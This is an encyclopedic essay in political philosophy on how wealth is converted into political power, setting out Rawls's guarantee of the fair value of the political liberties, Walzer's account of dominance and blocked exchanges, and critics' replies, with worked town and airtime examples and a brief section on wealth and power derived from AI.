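# Conversion of economic advantage into political control in theories of justice

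## What does it mean to turn wealth into political control?

The conversion of economic advantage into political control is a problem in theories of justice, which deal with how a society should share out its goods and burdens. *Conversion* means using an advantage in one area of life to gain an advantage in another. Parents who pay for tutors convert money into school places, and a minister who steers a contract to a cousin converts office into money. Philosophers worry most about the conversion of wealth into political power. A billionaire in a democracy has one vote, like everyone else, but can also pay for campaigns, lobbyists and newspapers. Many people who accept the billionaire's fortune object to its use to control votes, laws and public opinion.

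Two American philosophers supply the main accounts. John Rawls (1921–2002) allowed inequalities of income and wealth provided that they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. He called this the difference principle. In his 1981 lecture *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, he also required that everyone, whatever their social or economic position, have a fair opportunity to hold office and influence political decisions. He called this the fair value of the political liberties. Michael Walzer, in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), treated each social good, such as medical care, public honour or money, as a "sphere" with its own proper rule of distribution. He argued that injustice lies in dominance. Knoll (2019) explains in *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice* that a good is dominant when having it enables people to command a wide range of other goods.

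Both men assumed that wealth and power can be separated, which few people believed for most of history. Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen, in *The Wealth-Power Nexus*, describe a tenth-century Byzantine emperor who forbade poor peasants to sell their land to nobles and presented the law as protection for the poor. They think it more likely that he feared aristocrats with enough land to challenge him. Citizens of the ancient and medieval city republics reasoned similarly, and some cities redistributed land to try to keep power dispersed. Modern liberals instead distinguished a private realm, where people may pursue their own interests in the market, from a public one, where lawmakers should serve everybody, and hoped that inequality in the first would not affect the second. Many of them also wanted to restrict the vote to property owners, for fear that the poor would use it to expropriate the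 rich. Karl Marx thought the separation was a contradiction that would end only when the economy came under democratic control. The conversion of wealth into political control is a distinct complaint only for someone who separates the two realms as the liberals did, or in a similar way.

### Two towns

Two towns can have the same inequality of wealth, yet wealth may decide who governs in only one of them. Suppose Alder and Birch each have ten thousand adults, and the richest hundred in each own half the property. In Alder, council candidates raise their own campaign money, the law allows gifts of any size, and nobody has won a seat in twenty years without the backing of several of the hundred. Birch funds every campaign from taxes, caps private gifts at the price of a restaurant meal, and publishes a record of each meeting between a councillor and a business. When a quarry owner in Alder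 wants to dig closer to the houses, he telephones the councillors whose campaigns he paid for. A quarry owner in Birch who wants the same thing gets three minutes at the public meeting, like everybody else.

Freiman (2012), in *Equal Political Liberties*, argues that unequal wealth and unequal political power can each exist without the other. The rich may choose not to spend their extra wealth on politics. He compares combs, which rich and poor own in roughly equal numbers, presumably because the rich have little desire to stockpile them. And in a town where everyone owned the same amount, some people would spend their share on politics and others on boats, so the first group would end up with more political power.

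Birch is a stipulated case, and in real towns wealth may still turn into political power. *To Protect Democracy from Oligarchy We Must Fight Inequality, but also Hierarchy* (2025), an essay on the Blog of the APA, treats as fundamental the question of whether anyone can separate wealth from political power at all. Lovett (2025), in *Wealth, Power, and Equality*, is more confident. He thinks that bans on private donations and limits on lobbying can largely break the link, and he cites Sweden, where he says money buys much less political influence than in the United States. The two countries differ in many ways besides their rules on political money, so the comparison is rough.

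Judging Alder unjust does not settle whether Birch is unjust too. Walzer could accept Birch's large fortunes as long as they bought neither power nor anything else he thinks money should not buy. Lovett could not, because a rich resident of Birch can still pay other people to do what he wants, and Lovett counts that as objectionable power over them even if none of it reaches the council. His remedy is complete equality of wealth. Under Rawls's principles, Alder fails the test of fair value, and either town fails the difference principle if smaller fortunes at the top would leave the poorest better off.

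A person can also object to wealth *because* it can be converted into political power. In *Having Too Much*, Robeyns (2023) defends limitarianism, the view that nobody should have more money than they need to flourish fully. Her two reasons are that surplus money is easily converted into political power and that it could meet urgent needs. Neither reason would count against wealth if political equality were secure and nobody were in want. So two people who both condemn Alder may disagree about the remedy. One may favour insulation, which leaves wealth unequal but stops it from buying political power, as the rules in Birch do. The other may favour dispersal, which spreads or caps wealth so that nobody has enough to buy political power.

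### Influence and control

*Political influence* is the ability to make a political decision more or less likely. Freiman reads Rawls as requiring that income and wealth not affect the probability that a citizen's input changes the outcome. *Political control* is influence so great that others can no longer effectively contest the decision.

Suppose the quarry owner in Alder had a 40 per cent chance of getting his permit, and a telephone call raised it to 60 per cent. He has considerable influence, but his neighbours can still pack the meeting, go to court or run their own candidate, and a housing firm that wants the same land can spend as much as he does and push the odds back to where they were. Now suppose he also finances every candidate with a hope of winning, owns the only newspaper and chose the panel that hears appeals. His neighbours may speak and vote as before, but nothing they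 do will change the result. He then has control, and may get his permit without making the call.

Rawls used both "control" and "influence". He set out to answer the complaint, which he attributed to radical democrats and socialists, that people with greater wealth and responsibility "can control the course of legislation to their advantage". In reply, he offered a guarantee of the opportunity to *influence* decisions. This is a stricter standard, since a country could fall well short of it long before any rich person controlled anything. The emphasis on contesting decisions comes instead from the republican tradition of political thought, whose followers understand freedom as the absence of a master. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Knoll quotes, describes the ideal as a "contestatory citizenry", whose members question every part of government and insist on a hand in making law.

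Control of a political decision is also different from an employer's power over staff. Bennett and colleagues distinguish "wealth in the state", where the rich capture public policy and act on others through it, from "power in the economy", where they act on others directly, as a dominant firm does when it sets prices. Each can reinforce the other. A company lobbies for an unfair advantage, uses it to strengthen its hold on the market, and spends some of the proceeds on more lobbying.

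### Three routes from money to power

Wealth influences political decisions mainly through votes and offices, lawmaking, and public opinion. Christiano (2012), in *Money in Politics*, divides these influences slightly differently, into money for votes, money as gatekeeper, money as a means of influencing opinion, and money as independent political power, but all four fit within the three routes above.

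The everyday way to turn wealth into votes and offices is a campaign donation. A property developer, for example, gives to a council candidate who has always favoured building. She wins and votes as she would have without the money, so the donation is not a bribe. This seems to be the usual pattern. La Vie des idées' *Money Is the Gatekeeper of Politics* reports that researchers find politicians do not often change their votes for money, and that donors more typically back politicians who already champion their economic interests. The money still matters, because a candidate whom no donor likes may never reach the ballot. Robeyns, following Christiano, adds that citizens with nothing to give may then find nobody on the ballot who represents their views.

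Firms can use their wealth to influence the law after an election. Bennett and colleagues give the example of Walmart, the American retailer, which spent between $6 million and $8 million a year on lobbying over roughly a decade. It lobbied against a rise in the federal minimum wage and in favour of food stamps, the federal programme that helps poor Americans buy groceries. Shoppers spend about $13 billion of food stamps a year at Walmart, and a significant part of that comes from the company's own employees. These figures show that Walmart had a motive and made an effort to influence policy, but not whether Congress would have acted differently without the lobbying. Lobbying is only the most visible method. A firm can also give a busy legislator the finished draft of a clause, or press for the appointment of a friendly regulator.

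The rich can sometimes turn wealth into political control without spending any of it. Robeyns describes firms that threaten to move polluting production abroad if an elected government tightens its emission rules, which is the sort of thing Christiano means by money as independent political power. The threat counts as conversion because it is a use of wealth. The case is harder when investors leave a country simply because returns look better elsewhere, and the government changes its policy to win them back. Bennett and colleagues class this as an "emergent" influence, one that nobody intends. It is a borderline case of conversion, because conversion implies that somebody is using the advantage.

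The Economist's *As inequality grows, so does the political influence of the rich* mentions financing nominally apolitical think-tanks and buying media outlets as common ways to shape public opinion. An owner may use a newspaper to swing a particular vote, but often the effect is subtler, influencing which problems the public thinks deserve attention. Owners of social media platforms have comparable power through the rules that determine whose posts people see. Shaping opinion can also overlap with campaign spending. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher who reviewed Walzer's book for The New York Review of Books in 1983, thought that wealth influenced politics chiefly by buying television time, which does both.

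Anyone with a few dollars to spare can take these routes, but the rich sacrifice much less welfare by doing so. A poor household that gives a hundred dollars to a campaign may have to go without groceries. Robeyns points out that a person who already has more than a flourishing life requires loses almost no welfare by giving the same amount, so the rich are both better able to spend on politics and more likely to do it.

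### Wealth from AI and command over AI

On all these routes, the rich person pays somebody or holds an asset that others fear to lose. The same is true of *AI-derived wealth*, the money and assets that people earn by building, owning or financing AI systems. A founder who became a billionaire through her shares in an AI company has the same options as an oil heir. She can give to candidates, hire lobbyists or buy a newspaper. Her money can affect political decisions only once she spends it or somebody expects her to.

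*AI capability* is command over what AI systems do, such as persuading, analysing or administering, and it may have political effects without anyone buying influence. Someone who writes the standing instructions for an assistant that millions of voters consult could tilt its answers about a referendum without paying any voter, editor or official. Similarly, a person who directs the system a ministry uses to award a benefit could change who receives it without any change to the statute.

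Philosophers and lawyers have described roughly this kind of power in other settings. Lovett imagines a master rhetorician so eloquent, smart and charismatic that he can persuade you to do whatever he wants. Although no payment is involved, Lovett regards the relationship as unequal and thinks you have reason to free yourself from it. He thinks such power normally stays small, because people are good at resisting persuasion when they want to, and because someone you can persuade on one subject can often persuade you on another. But he was writing about humans, and persuasion may not run in both directions between a company's AI assistant and the person using it. In the volume edited by Bennett and colleagues, Anna Gerbrandy and Pauline Phoa use "modern bigness" to mean large technology companies' ability to project several types of power across personal, social, economic and political life.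 They argue that competition law traditionally deals only with market power.

The same people often have both wealth and capability, and each can produce the other. A company can sell access to its AI systems, and anyone with enough money can rent or build such systems. But an actor can have one without much of the other. A pension fund with a small stake in an AI company has wealth derived from AI but almost no say over what the company's models tell people. A salaried engineer who sets a model's instructions may have considerable capability without being wealthy. A cap on campaign donations would constrain a billionaire founder but leave the engineer's capability unchanged.

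## What does Rawls require, and why only for the political liberties?

Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, talents, religion or plans. He called this imagined situation the original position, and he thought people in it would choose two principles of justice. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. Rawls lists freedom of thought and conscience, the political liberties (chiefly the rights to vote and to hold office), freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rights that come with the rule of law. The second principle covers inequalities of income, wealth and position. Everyone must have a fair chance at the better positions, and the inequalities must satisfy the difference principle.

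Rawls gives the first principle priority over the second. A government may limit one basic liberty to protect another, but not to make the country richer. For example, it may not take the vote from a group whose members keep blocking policies that would speed up growth, even if they would receive the gains themselves. Anything included in the first principle therefore cannot be traded for economic gains, so it matters a great deal what the principle includes.

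### The same right, worth more to some

A night cleaner and the owner of a television station have the same legal right to speak against a new tax, but the owner can reach half the country. Radical democrats and socialists thought such rights were merely formal, and Rawls began his answer to them by distinguishing a liberty from its worth. A basic liberty consists of what the law entitles people to do and forbids others to obstruct. Its *worth* is how useful it is to a particular person. In this sense, poverty and ignorance reduce the worth of the cleaner's liberty but not the liberty itself. Davenport (1996), in *A Critique of Rawls's Arguments for the Lexical Priority of Liberties*, quotes the version in Rawls's first book, *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where the worth of liberty is proportional to how far people can advance within the legal framework.

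Rawls accepted that most liberties would be worth more to some people than to others. A rich Catholic can fly to Rome every Easter and a poor one cannot, though both have the same freedom of religion. If the poor Catholic is among the worst off, the difference principle compensates her in one sense, because she would have even less to spend on her goals under any other arrangement. Rawls admitted that the distinction between liberty and its worth is only a definition and settles no substantive question.

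Norman Daniels pressed the socialists' complaint in a 1975 essay on equal liberty and its unequal worth. People in the original position insist on equal liberties because they want to use them, for example to worship, speak and vote. They seem to have just as much reason to insist on liberties of equal worth. If they insist on this, they cannot also accept the large inequalities of wealth that make the worth of their liberties unequal.

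Rawls thanked Daniels for raising the question, but conceded the point only for the political liberties. They are the only liberties whose fair value the first principle guarantees. The idea was already in the 1971 book, but Rawls admitted that he had explained it too little and that readers could easily miss it.

### Roughly equal chances

Under Rawls's guarantee, citizens who are "similarly gifted and motivated" have roughly equal chances of influencing policy and winning office, whatever their class. Suppose two women have the same talent for argument and the same interest in politics, but one is a bus driver's daughter and the other a banker's. If the banker's daughter is three times as likely to reach the legislature because of her family's money, the society violates the guarantee. The guarantee still allows both women to get further than a neighbour who is less articulate and less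 interested in politics.

Edmundson (2014), in *Fair Value of Political Liberty and Ownership of the Means of Production*, notices a loophole in this wording. If poor children go to bad schools and conclude that politics is not for people like them, few will grow up as gifted or motivated as the rich, and the society could satisfy the wording even if bankers' children filled the legislature. He thinks Rawls meant to close the loophole, since the other principles should already have broken the link between class and political skill. On his reading, people from different classes need roughly equal chances of *acquiring* the skill and drive, and roughly equal chances of using them to some effect. The guarantee also means that people who stay out of politics would have had about as much influence as anyone else if they had taken part.

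Natural differences in charisma and eloquence would remain even then. Queralt and González-Ricoy, in *The ballot and the wallet*, would leave them alone. A government could remove them only by restricting what persuasive people may say, and they think this would do more damage than the inequality does.

Edmundson asks how to measure political influence objectively, and Rawls supplied no way to measure whether a society had met his standard. A judge can check whether every adult has a vote more easily than whether two people's chances of influencing politics are roughly equal. Rawls's comparison with markets suggests a partial reply. He thought fair value at least as important as keeping markets competitive, and governments break up monopolies without being able to say exactly how competitive a market is. He expected societies to learn by trial and error. His one guideline for countries with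 private ownership was to keep political parties independent of large concentrations of private power, with the public paying much of the cost of politics.

### Politics has limited space

Rawls singles out the political liberties mainly because the political process has limited space. He describes this process as a public facility for making laws and filling offices, to which all citizens should have fair access. A legislature has a fixed number of seats, a ballot can hold only so many serious candidates, and voters have limited attention. People with greater means can therefore join together to exclude people with less, without breaking a law or taking away anybody's rights.

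Suppose a town's only television station has ten hours of political airtime before an election and divides it in proportion to what people spend. One rich donor has $10,000 to spend, and a hundred poor citizens have $10 each. Together the poor citizens have $1,000 of the $11,000, so they get 9.1 per cent of the airtime, or about 55 minutes. Economic growth then raises the donor's money to $40,000 and the poor citizens' combined money to $2,000. Each poor citizen has twice as much money as before, but their combined share of the airtime falls to 4.8 per cent, or about 29 minutes.

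If they had wanted bread, each poor citizen could have bought twice as many loaves at the old price, whatever the donor bought. But the value of a dollar spent on politics depends on how many dollars other people spend. If the poor citizens' total means are *P* and the donor's are *D*, the poor citizens' share of the airtime is *P*/(*P* + *D*). If *P* grows by a factor *a* and *D* by a factor *b*, their share becomes *aP*/(*aP* + *bD*), which is smaller whenever *b* is larger than *a*. The difference principle makes the poor citizens' means as large as possible but sets no limit on *b*. Layman (2016) points out in *The Fair Value of Economic Liberty* that the principle does not limit the size of inequalities at all, provided that they benefit the worst off.

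The town can now choose between three sets of economic rules. The first leaves everyone's means unchanged, the second produces moderate growth, and the third produces the high growth just described.

| Economic rules | Donor's means | Each poor citizen's means | Poor citizens' joint share of airtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | $10,000 | $10 | 9.1% |
| Moderate growth | $12,000 | $15 | 11.1% |
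| High growth | $40,000 | $20 | 4.8% |

The difference principle selects high growth because the poor have the most money under it, but they also have the least airtime. The compensation Rawls offered for other liberties is therefore not available here. He could tell the poor Catholic that no other arrangement would take her closer to Rome, but both of the other arrangements would give a poor citizen of this town more airtime. To get back to 9.1 per cent of the airtime under high growth, she and her neighbours would need $40 each, which means their money would have to grow as fast as the donor's.

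In a real election, the donor may spend his money on other things, his advertisements may persuade nobody, or the station may add airtime. If the station doubled the total to twenty hours, the poor would have 57 minutes, slightly more than at the start, but the donor would have just over nineteen hours and voters would have no more time to watch. Layman makes a similar point about influence in general, saying that the total need not be fixed so long as some people have much less because others have more. Rawls said only that we cannot be sure the inequalities permitted by the difference principle will be small enough to prevent exclusion, and the example supports that claim.

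Davenport suspects that the difference principle may fail to contain growing inequality in the worth of liberties generally. Rawls later replied to complaints of this kind, in a passage Edmundson quotes, that the principles work as a unit and that the difference principle should not be applied until fair value is secure. In the town, high growth is therefore acceptable only if something prevents the donor from buying up the airtime. The town could allocate the airtime by some fairer rule, or it could choose economic rules that leave him with less money. Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Completing Rawls's Arguments for Equal Political Liberty and its Fair Value*, doubts that public money for campaigns would be enough, because the rich would still have more leisure, more education and better-organised lobbyists. She thinks fair value may allow only small differences in wealth.

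### Fair procedures and just laws

The donor in the town might use his nine and a half hours to attack the rules that doubled the poor citizens' means. Rawls argues next that politics decides the laws that regulate everything else, including property and taxation, so a group that dominates politics can also protect its economic position. He thought that without fair value, just institutions were unlikely to come into being or to last. He denied ranking political life above other ways of living. He wanted a procedure in which citizens meet as equals, as they do in the original position.

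Edmundson calls the tendency of social and economic advantages to become political ones the "fact of domination", and finds the mechanism in *A Theory of Justice*. People with greater means first gain control of public debate, which gives them more influence over legislation. Eventually they carry the most weight on the questions they agree about, mostly those that affect their own privileges. Rawls added that constitutional governments had never seriously tried to prevent this.

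Edmundson (2020), in *What is the Argument for the Fair Value of Political Liberty?*, complains that Rawls never clearly explained why people in the original position would choose the guarantee. Edmundson reconstructs the argument from two strands in Rawls's writings and compares Rawls's theory with a rival that differs only in leaving the guarantee out. This is the right comparison because the rival already has equal votes, free speech, fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle, so praise for democracy in general will not decide between them. The risk of leaving fair value to ordinary politics might. In his earlier paper, Edmundson argues that people writing a constitution would know about the fact of domination and should not gamble on it. If they left the remedy to later legislators, the wealthy might already have enough influence to weaken it. He also concludes that only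 public ownership of the major means of production would be safe, rather than the widely spread private ownership that Rawls also allowed, but a reader can accept the argument about timing without accepting that conclusion.

Queralt and González-Ricoy object to the claim about just laws on the grounds that citizens with equal influence can use it for ill, for instance to cancel other people's rights, and that whether equal influence produces better laws is a question for social scientists. They add that one vote in a large country changes almost nothing. So even if political equality improves the laws, each citizen may gain nothing from her own share of influence.

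Krishnamurthy considers a case in which equal votes hurt the poorest. The rich are 10 per cent of a society, the poor 60 per cent and the very poorest 30 per cent. The difference principle favours a scheme that would give these groups 40, 25 and 20 units of wealth respectively. The poor, who have a majority, prefer a scheme that would give the three groups 30, 27 and 18. Extra votes for the rich would block that scheme, but they wouldn't reliably protect the poorest. The rich side with the poorest here only because they would get 40 units instead of 30, and they would presumably prefer a third scheme that offered 50, 22 and 15. Krishnamurthy's solution is a more egalitarian principle for distributing wealth.

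The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed giving extra votes to the educated. Rawls conceded that this could be just if the people with fewer votes benefited, above all through greater security for their other liberties. Krishnamurthy doubts that anyone could show in practice that they would benefit, because people, including the educated, favour their own interests when they judge what would help the worst off. Her objection is a reason not to adopt Mill's scheme, but it does not show that unequal influence is unjust when those with less influence do benefit. Rawls needed a further reason to reach that conclusion.

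### Why not guarantee every liberty?

Rawls thought that a guarantee covering all the basic liberties would be irrational, superfluous or socially divisive, depending on what it meant. It might require equal shares of all "primary goods", his term for things people need whatever their aims, such as rights, opportunities and income. He considered this irrational because a society would lose the benefits of efficiency and could not organise itself properly. Or it might assure everyone a fixed bundle of goods. He considered this superfluous because the difference principle already gives the worst off as much as possible, and some part of that can be regarded as the bundle.

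The divisive version would give people what they need for the interests they care about most. Some believers feel obliged to make long pilgrimages or build magnificent temples, while others need only a quiet room. To make religious freedom worth the same to all of them, the state would have to give the temple-builders far more money, and Rawls expected religious conflict to follow. He had the same objection to distributing goods so that everyone achieves an equal fraction of their aims, which would reward people for having expensive aims.

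This does not fully answer Daniels. The objection to equal shares is that they are inefficient, but Rawls did not normally let efficiency outweigh a basic liberty. If the worth of a liberty matters as much as the liberty itself, efficiency should not outweigh its worth either. The town in the airtime example suggests a better reply. A poor Catholic saving for a pilgrimage does best under high growth, where she has $20. Cutting the donor's $40,000 fortune would not help her make the trip, but it would increase her share of the political airtime. People therefore have reason to care mainly about their absolute wealth when they exercise religious liberty, and about their relative wealth when they exercise political liberty.

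How much a person has relative to others also matters outside politics. Rule-of-law rights are on Rawls's list of basic liberties, and a tenant in court may do worse if her landlord hires three barristers than if neither of them has a lawyer. Edmundson remarks that free speech is worth more to a citizen who owns a newspaper than to one who has no time to read it. Queralt and González-Ricoy cautiously describe political power as *more* competitive than the goods that other liberties provide.

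The best defence of Rawls's decision to single out the political liberties is that the political process has limited space and makes the law. Tenants with a fair share of political influence can press for a law that provides free lawyers, but free lawyers would not give them that share of influence, at least not directly. This is a good reason to protect the political liberties first but a weak reason to protect only them, and it leaves open whether access to the courts needs its own guarantee. Rawls claimed only that it was "not implausible" to give the political liberties alone this special protection.

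Steven Wall, who doubts that the political liberties deserve special standing, thinks Rawls gives them special protection because Rawls considers them more important than the other liberties. On that reading, the guarantee would be hard to defend. Edmundson notes that Rawls gave the political liberties less intrinsic value than freedom of conscience, and that it seems odd to protect the less valuable liberties more strongly. Layman replies to Wall that the political liberties get special treatment because wealth threatens their worth in a way that it does not threaten the worth of the others, rather than because Rawls thought them more important.

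### Self-respect

More fundamentally, Wall questions whether people need equal political influence at all if they have equal civil liberties and a fair share of wealth. Several of Rawls's arguments do little to answer this doubt. One is that suffragettes and American civil rights campaigners took great risks for political equality, which suggests that people find its absence unbearable. But as Queralt and González-Ricoy point out, these campaigners were mainly demanding formal rights, and a reasonable person might give up some influence for a higher income. Another argument is that taking part in politics develops a sense of justice by making people weigh the interests of others. Wall answers that families and workplaces can do this too. Even if politics does it best, that doesn't show that everyone's influence must be equal.

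The argument that Queralt and González-Ricoy find more promising starts from self-respect. Rawls defined self-respect as a person's secure sense of her own worth, as well as confidence that her plans are worth pursuing and that she can carry them out. He wrote that without it people "sink into apathy and cynicism", and he thought that people in the original position would go to almost any length to protect it. He later said that he should have discussed the connection between self-respect and fair value in his first book. Krishnamurthy links that admission to Daniels's essay and tries to complete the argument herself.

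Krishnamurthy begins with how a society makes decisions. Rawls thought that citizens are equals because they share two capacities: to understand and act on principles of justice, and to form and pursue an idea of a good life. Suppose private donations pay for election campaigns, so that the views of the rich shape public life much more than those of the poor. The country could pay for campaigns from taxes but chooses not to. Krishnamurthy thinks this choice implies that poor people's judgements about justice and the public good are less valuable. Her argument requires that the country have an alternative, since a country with no other way to run elections would not be insulting anybody.

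Krishnamurthy also argues from political outcomes. In her example, the poor live mostly in one province and lose one political contest after another. The government builds many of the country's garbage dumps there and spends less on the province's schools and roads. The residents can reasonably conclude that their interests matter less to the state. Krishnamurthy concedes that this argument is weaker than the one about decision-making, because it would no longer apply if the rich used their extra influence to advance everybody's interests equally.

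Not every difference in power is an insult. Hardly anyone feels degraded because a Supreme Court judge has more authority than they do. Krishnamurthy explains that this is because most people lack the knowledge or temperament for the job, or never wanted it. Wealth is a different sort of reason for unequal power, because it has nothing to do with how well somebody would judge a public question.

The argument from self-respect assumes that people need political equality to respect themselves. Rawls discussed a possible counterexample, a caste society whose members all believe they are equally noble in the eyes of God, and replied that its hierarchy rests on a false belief about the natural order. Krishnamurthy finds this reply unsatisfying because it is hard to reconcile with the respect Rawls usually showed for religious belief. She says instead that the argument concerns the self-respect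 appropriate to people who see themselves as free and equal citizens, and that such people value having a say. Her version avoids disputing religious beliefs, but it will not persuade anyone who rejects that view of citizenship.

Like Wall, the philosopher Jason Brennan objects that unequal influence is humiliating only because people see it that way. A society could attach no more shame to having little influence than to being a poor swimmer. Queralt and González-Ricoy accept that public insults depend partly on such shared beliefs, but reply that some features of political power would remain if the beliefs changed. The law applies within families, workplaces and churches, and overrides their own rules. The state can enforce it with physical force, and leaving the country is much harder than leaving a job. Wealthy people who can control such power don't need to persuade the poor of anything,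 so they have less reason to treat them as equals who are owed an explanation.

Queralt and González-Ricoy also use this reply against Christian Schemmel, who argues that poor citizens could keep their self-respect by working together, for example in a lively protest movement. They answer that people who control the law could ban the movement, and that this power matters even if nobody uses it. They claim that citizens in this position have good reason to find their standing insecure, whether or not they actually feel worthless.

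This is the best answer to Wall, and it also explains why the political liberties are a special case, a question Krishnamurthy set aside. But it fits political control better than political influence. If the quarry owner in Alder makes a telephone call that only improves his odds of getting a permit, he has not subjected his neighbours to his will. To condemn this smaller advantage, a defender of Rawls has to argue that letting money count at all is an insult, and that part of the argument depends more on shared beliefs.

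### Economic liberties

Because politics is competitive, people who want to add to Rawls's list of basic liberties face a different problem. Rawls included a right to personal property but not a right to own businesses or other means of production. In *Free Market Fairness* (2012), John Tomasi argues that this second right is basic too, because many people build their lives around a business of their own. His example is Amy, a college dropout who grooms pets for a living, saves her money and eventually opens her own shop. Tomasi expects protecting such liberties to lead to something close to a libertarian state, perhaps with a safety net.

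Layman accepts that economic liberties are basic and draws the opposite conclusion. He gives Amy a rival called Andy, who has the same talent and drive but inherited several million dollars. While Amy is still saving, Andy opens a chain of luxurious pet spas and corners the market. Both have the same legal right to run a business, but his is worth far more, and that reduces the worth of hers. If this is why the political liberties need a guarantee of fair value, economic liberties need one too, and the state must tax and redistribute heavily to provide it. Amy could try another trade, but Layman points out that Andy has enough capital to block her there or at least raise her costs.

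Rawls's simplest reply to Layman is that owning a business is not a basic liberty, so the argument is a problem only for those who, like Tomasi, think it is. A Rawlsian who agreed with Tomasi could reply that Andy's spas take Amy's customers but don't give him control over the laws she lives under. Only the part of the case for protecting the political liberties that concerns competition would then apply to her. Layman's argument needs only that part, so its success depends on whether competition alone can justify a guarantee. The example of the tenant facing three barristers gives some reason to think it sometimes can.

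Layman has some sympathy with a less demanding standard, on which people need liberties of adequate rather than equal worth. He thinks this might suit any basic liberty. By that standard, 29 minutes of airtime may be enough for a hundred citizens to make their case, however long the donor talks. But he adds a condition, borrowed from Pettit, that nobody's adequate share should depend on the goodwill of someone more powerful. He imagines that American slavery had survived and kindly masters gave their slaves more economic opportunity than any other system could. The arrangement would still be an outrage, because the slaves would enjoy their opportunities only as long as it suited their masters. The poor citizens' 29 minutes would be insecure in the same way if the donor could cut them to five by spending more, or have the station's rules rewritten.

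## What does Walzer mean by dominance, and which exchanges does he block?

Like Layman, Walzer objects to arrangements that leave some people at the mercy of others. He thinks that people who rebel in the name of equality want "no more bowing and scraping, fawning and toadying" (quoted in Knoll) and seldom care whether everyone owns the same things. He concludes that egalitarians should aim at a society free from domination. To dominate others, a person needs a good that those others want or fear. In different societies that good has been noble birth, land, capital, education, divine grace or state power. Walzer's theory is about how much else the holders of such a good should be able to get with it.

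### What a good means

Walzer asks what goods are before he asks how to divide them. He thinks that the members of a society create goods together and give them shared meanings. Reiner's introduction to a collection of essays, *Walzer and Justice* (2025), repeats Walzer's example of bread, which can be everyday food, the body of Christ, part of the Jewish Sabbath or a way to welcome a guest. If the gods demanded that people burn their bread, it would not be obvious that its use as food came first. Walzer therefore rejects Rawls's idea of primary goods, which people need whatever their aims. He thinks that once we understand what a good means to the people who value it, we know who should have it and why.

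As Walzer reads modern societies, medical care should go to the sick, public honour to people who deserve it, and offices to people qualified to fill them. Affection, though a good reason to marry someone, is a bad reason to appoint them as a tax inspector.

The meaning of a good can imply a rule against selling it. If judges sold a literary prize to the highest bidder, it would no longer mark out the best book, and before long nobody would want to buy it. Medical care is a harder case, because a hip operation works equally well whether or not the patient paid for it. To object to selling operations, Walzer has to show that the sale sends them to the wrong people.

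For Walzer, each good or set of goods with its own meaning forms a sphere, and "when meanings are distinct, distributions must be autonomous". A hospital, for example, should allocate care according to illness, regardless of wealth, holiness or connections. He accepts that this autonomy is only relative, because events in one sphere affect the others. Rich people may fall ill less often because they live in drier houses, and the hospital can't change that, only refuse to sell places in the queue.

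### Dominance and monopoly

Dominance is different from *monopoly*. A person or group has a monopoly of a good when they successfully hold it against all rivals. Suppose one family owns every sailboat on a lake, but the boats are useful only for sailing. The family has a monopoly, but sailboats are not dominant. Now suppose a government gives everyone the same number of coupons each month, and the coupons buy bread, exam results, court verdicts and council seats. The coupons are dominant, although nobody has a monopoly of them.

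Wealth is equally concentrated in Alder and Birch. It is dominant in Alder, but Birch's rules stop it from dominating politics. Walzer would call the richest hundred residents of either town monopolists in a loose sense. Knoll points out that the word is a little misleading, because one person rarely holds all of a good.

Walzer aims for what he calls *complex equality*, in which nobody's position in one sphere undercuts their position in another. If voters choose one citizen over another as mayor, the two become unequal in politics, but they are not unequal in general as long as the office doesn't bring the mayor better medical care, better schools for the mayor's children or business opportunities. In this example, power is the good that must not become dominant. Walzer thought money was the main dominant good in societies like his own, but his theory applies equally to officials who use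 their position to get rich.

### Why not make everyone equally rich?

Walzer thinks that *simple equality*, in which money can buy everything and everyone has the same amount of it, would defeat itself. Arneson (1990), in *Against "Complex Equality"*, gives an example in which three people start with equal sums. One of them spends everything on cotton candy, and the seller then has more than anyone else. To restore equality, the state would have to watch what people buy and sell, and keep moving money between them. This recalls an argument by the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, in which fans willingly pay to watch a basketball star and make him rich. Nozick objected that stopping such payments would violate people's rights. Walzer's objection is that breaking the monopoly of wealth this way would require a very powerful state, which ambitious people would then compete to control.

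Arneson has two good replies. First, Walzer defines simple equality as a regime in which everyone has the same money and everything is for sale, but nobody has to accept both parts. A country could equalise incomes and still forbid the sale of votes. Second, egalitarians can be moderate, ignoring small differences, reducing large ones, and giving way when equality would mean sacrificing too much of something else. An annual tax on the largest fortunes would require much less supervision than constant monitoring of every small purchase. Walzer's argument therefore counts against strict equality of money but not against milder forms of dispersal, such as Robeyns's upper limit on wealth. A state strong enough to cap fortunes would be worth capturing, as would one strong enough to stop fortunes from buying power.

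Walzer also allows inequality of money because he likes markets, within limits. According to *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a reader's summary of his chapter on money, he thinks someone who opens a restaurant or builds a better mousetrap should reap the reward. A merchant who flatters customers into buying things does no harm, provided he isn't selling people, votes or political influence, and hasn't cornered the wheat market during a drought. "It is one thing to clear the Temple of traders," Walzer writes, "quite another to clear the streets." He expected a more perfect market to produce smaller inequalities, because he blamed the largest ones on hierarchies of status and power. Arneson expects large inequalities even from a market confined to its own sphere. If he is right, the limits on what money can buy will have to withstand much more pressure than Walzer supposed.

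### What money may not buy

Walzer's general rule forbids giving people one social good, *x*, merely because they already have another, *y*, while ignoring what *x* means. Having *y* can still count if it bears on what *x* is for. A hospital may give a woman a surgeon's post because she has a medical degree, but not because her father paid for the new wing. Arneson notes that a society could obey this rule and still distribute goods badly. If an army drew lots for its medals, nobody would have converted another good into a medal, but the medals would not be awarded for bravery.

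A *blocked exchange* is a trade that law or custom forbids. Walzer lists fourteen kinds that he thinks American society blocks, or should. No one may buy human beings, verdicts in criminal trials, marriage and procreation rights, or the right to leave the country. People do not have to pay for freedom of speech, religion or assembly, and they cannot pay to escape military service or jury duty. The list also includes basic schooling, police protection, prizes, love and friendship, and things whose sale is a crime, such as murder.

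Votes, officials' decisions and offices are the three political items on the list. Although both buyer and seller agree to a vote sale, the seller trades away something that belongs partly to their neighbours. Suppose a factory owner needs 500 more votes to win a council seat and offers $50 for each. Every seller can reason that one vote rarely decides an election, so $50 is a good price for it. For $25,000, the factory owner wins power over everyone in town, including those who refused to sell.

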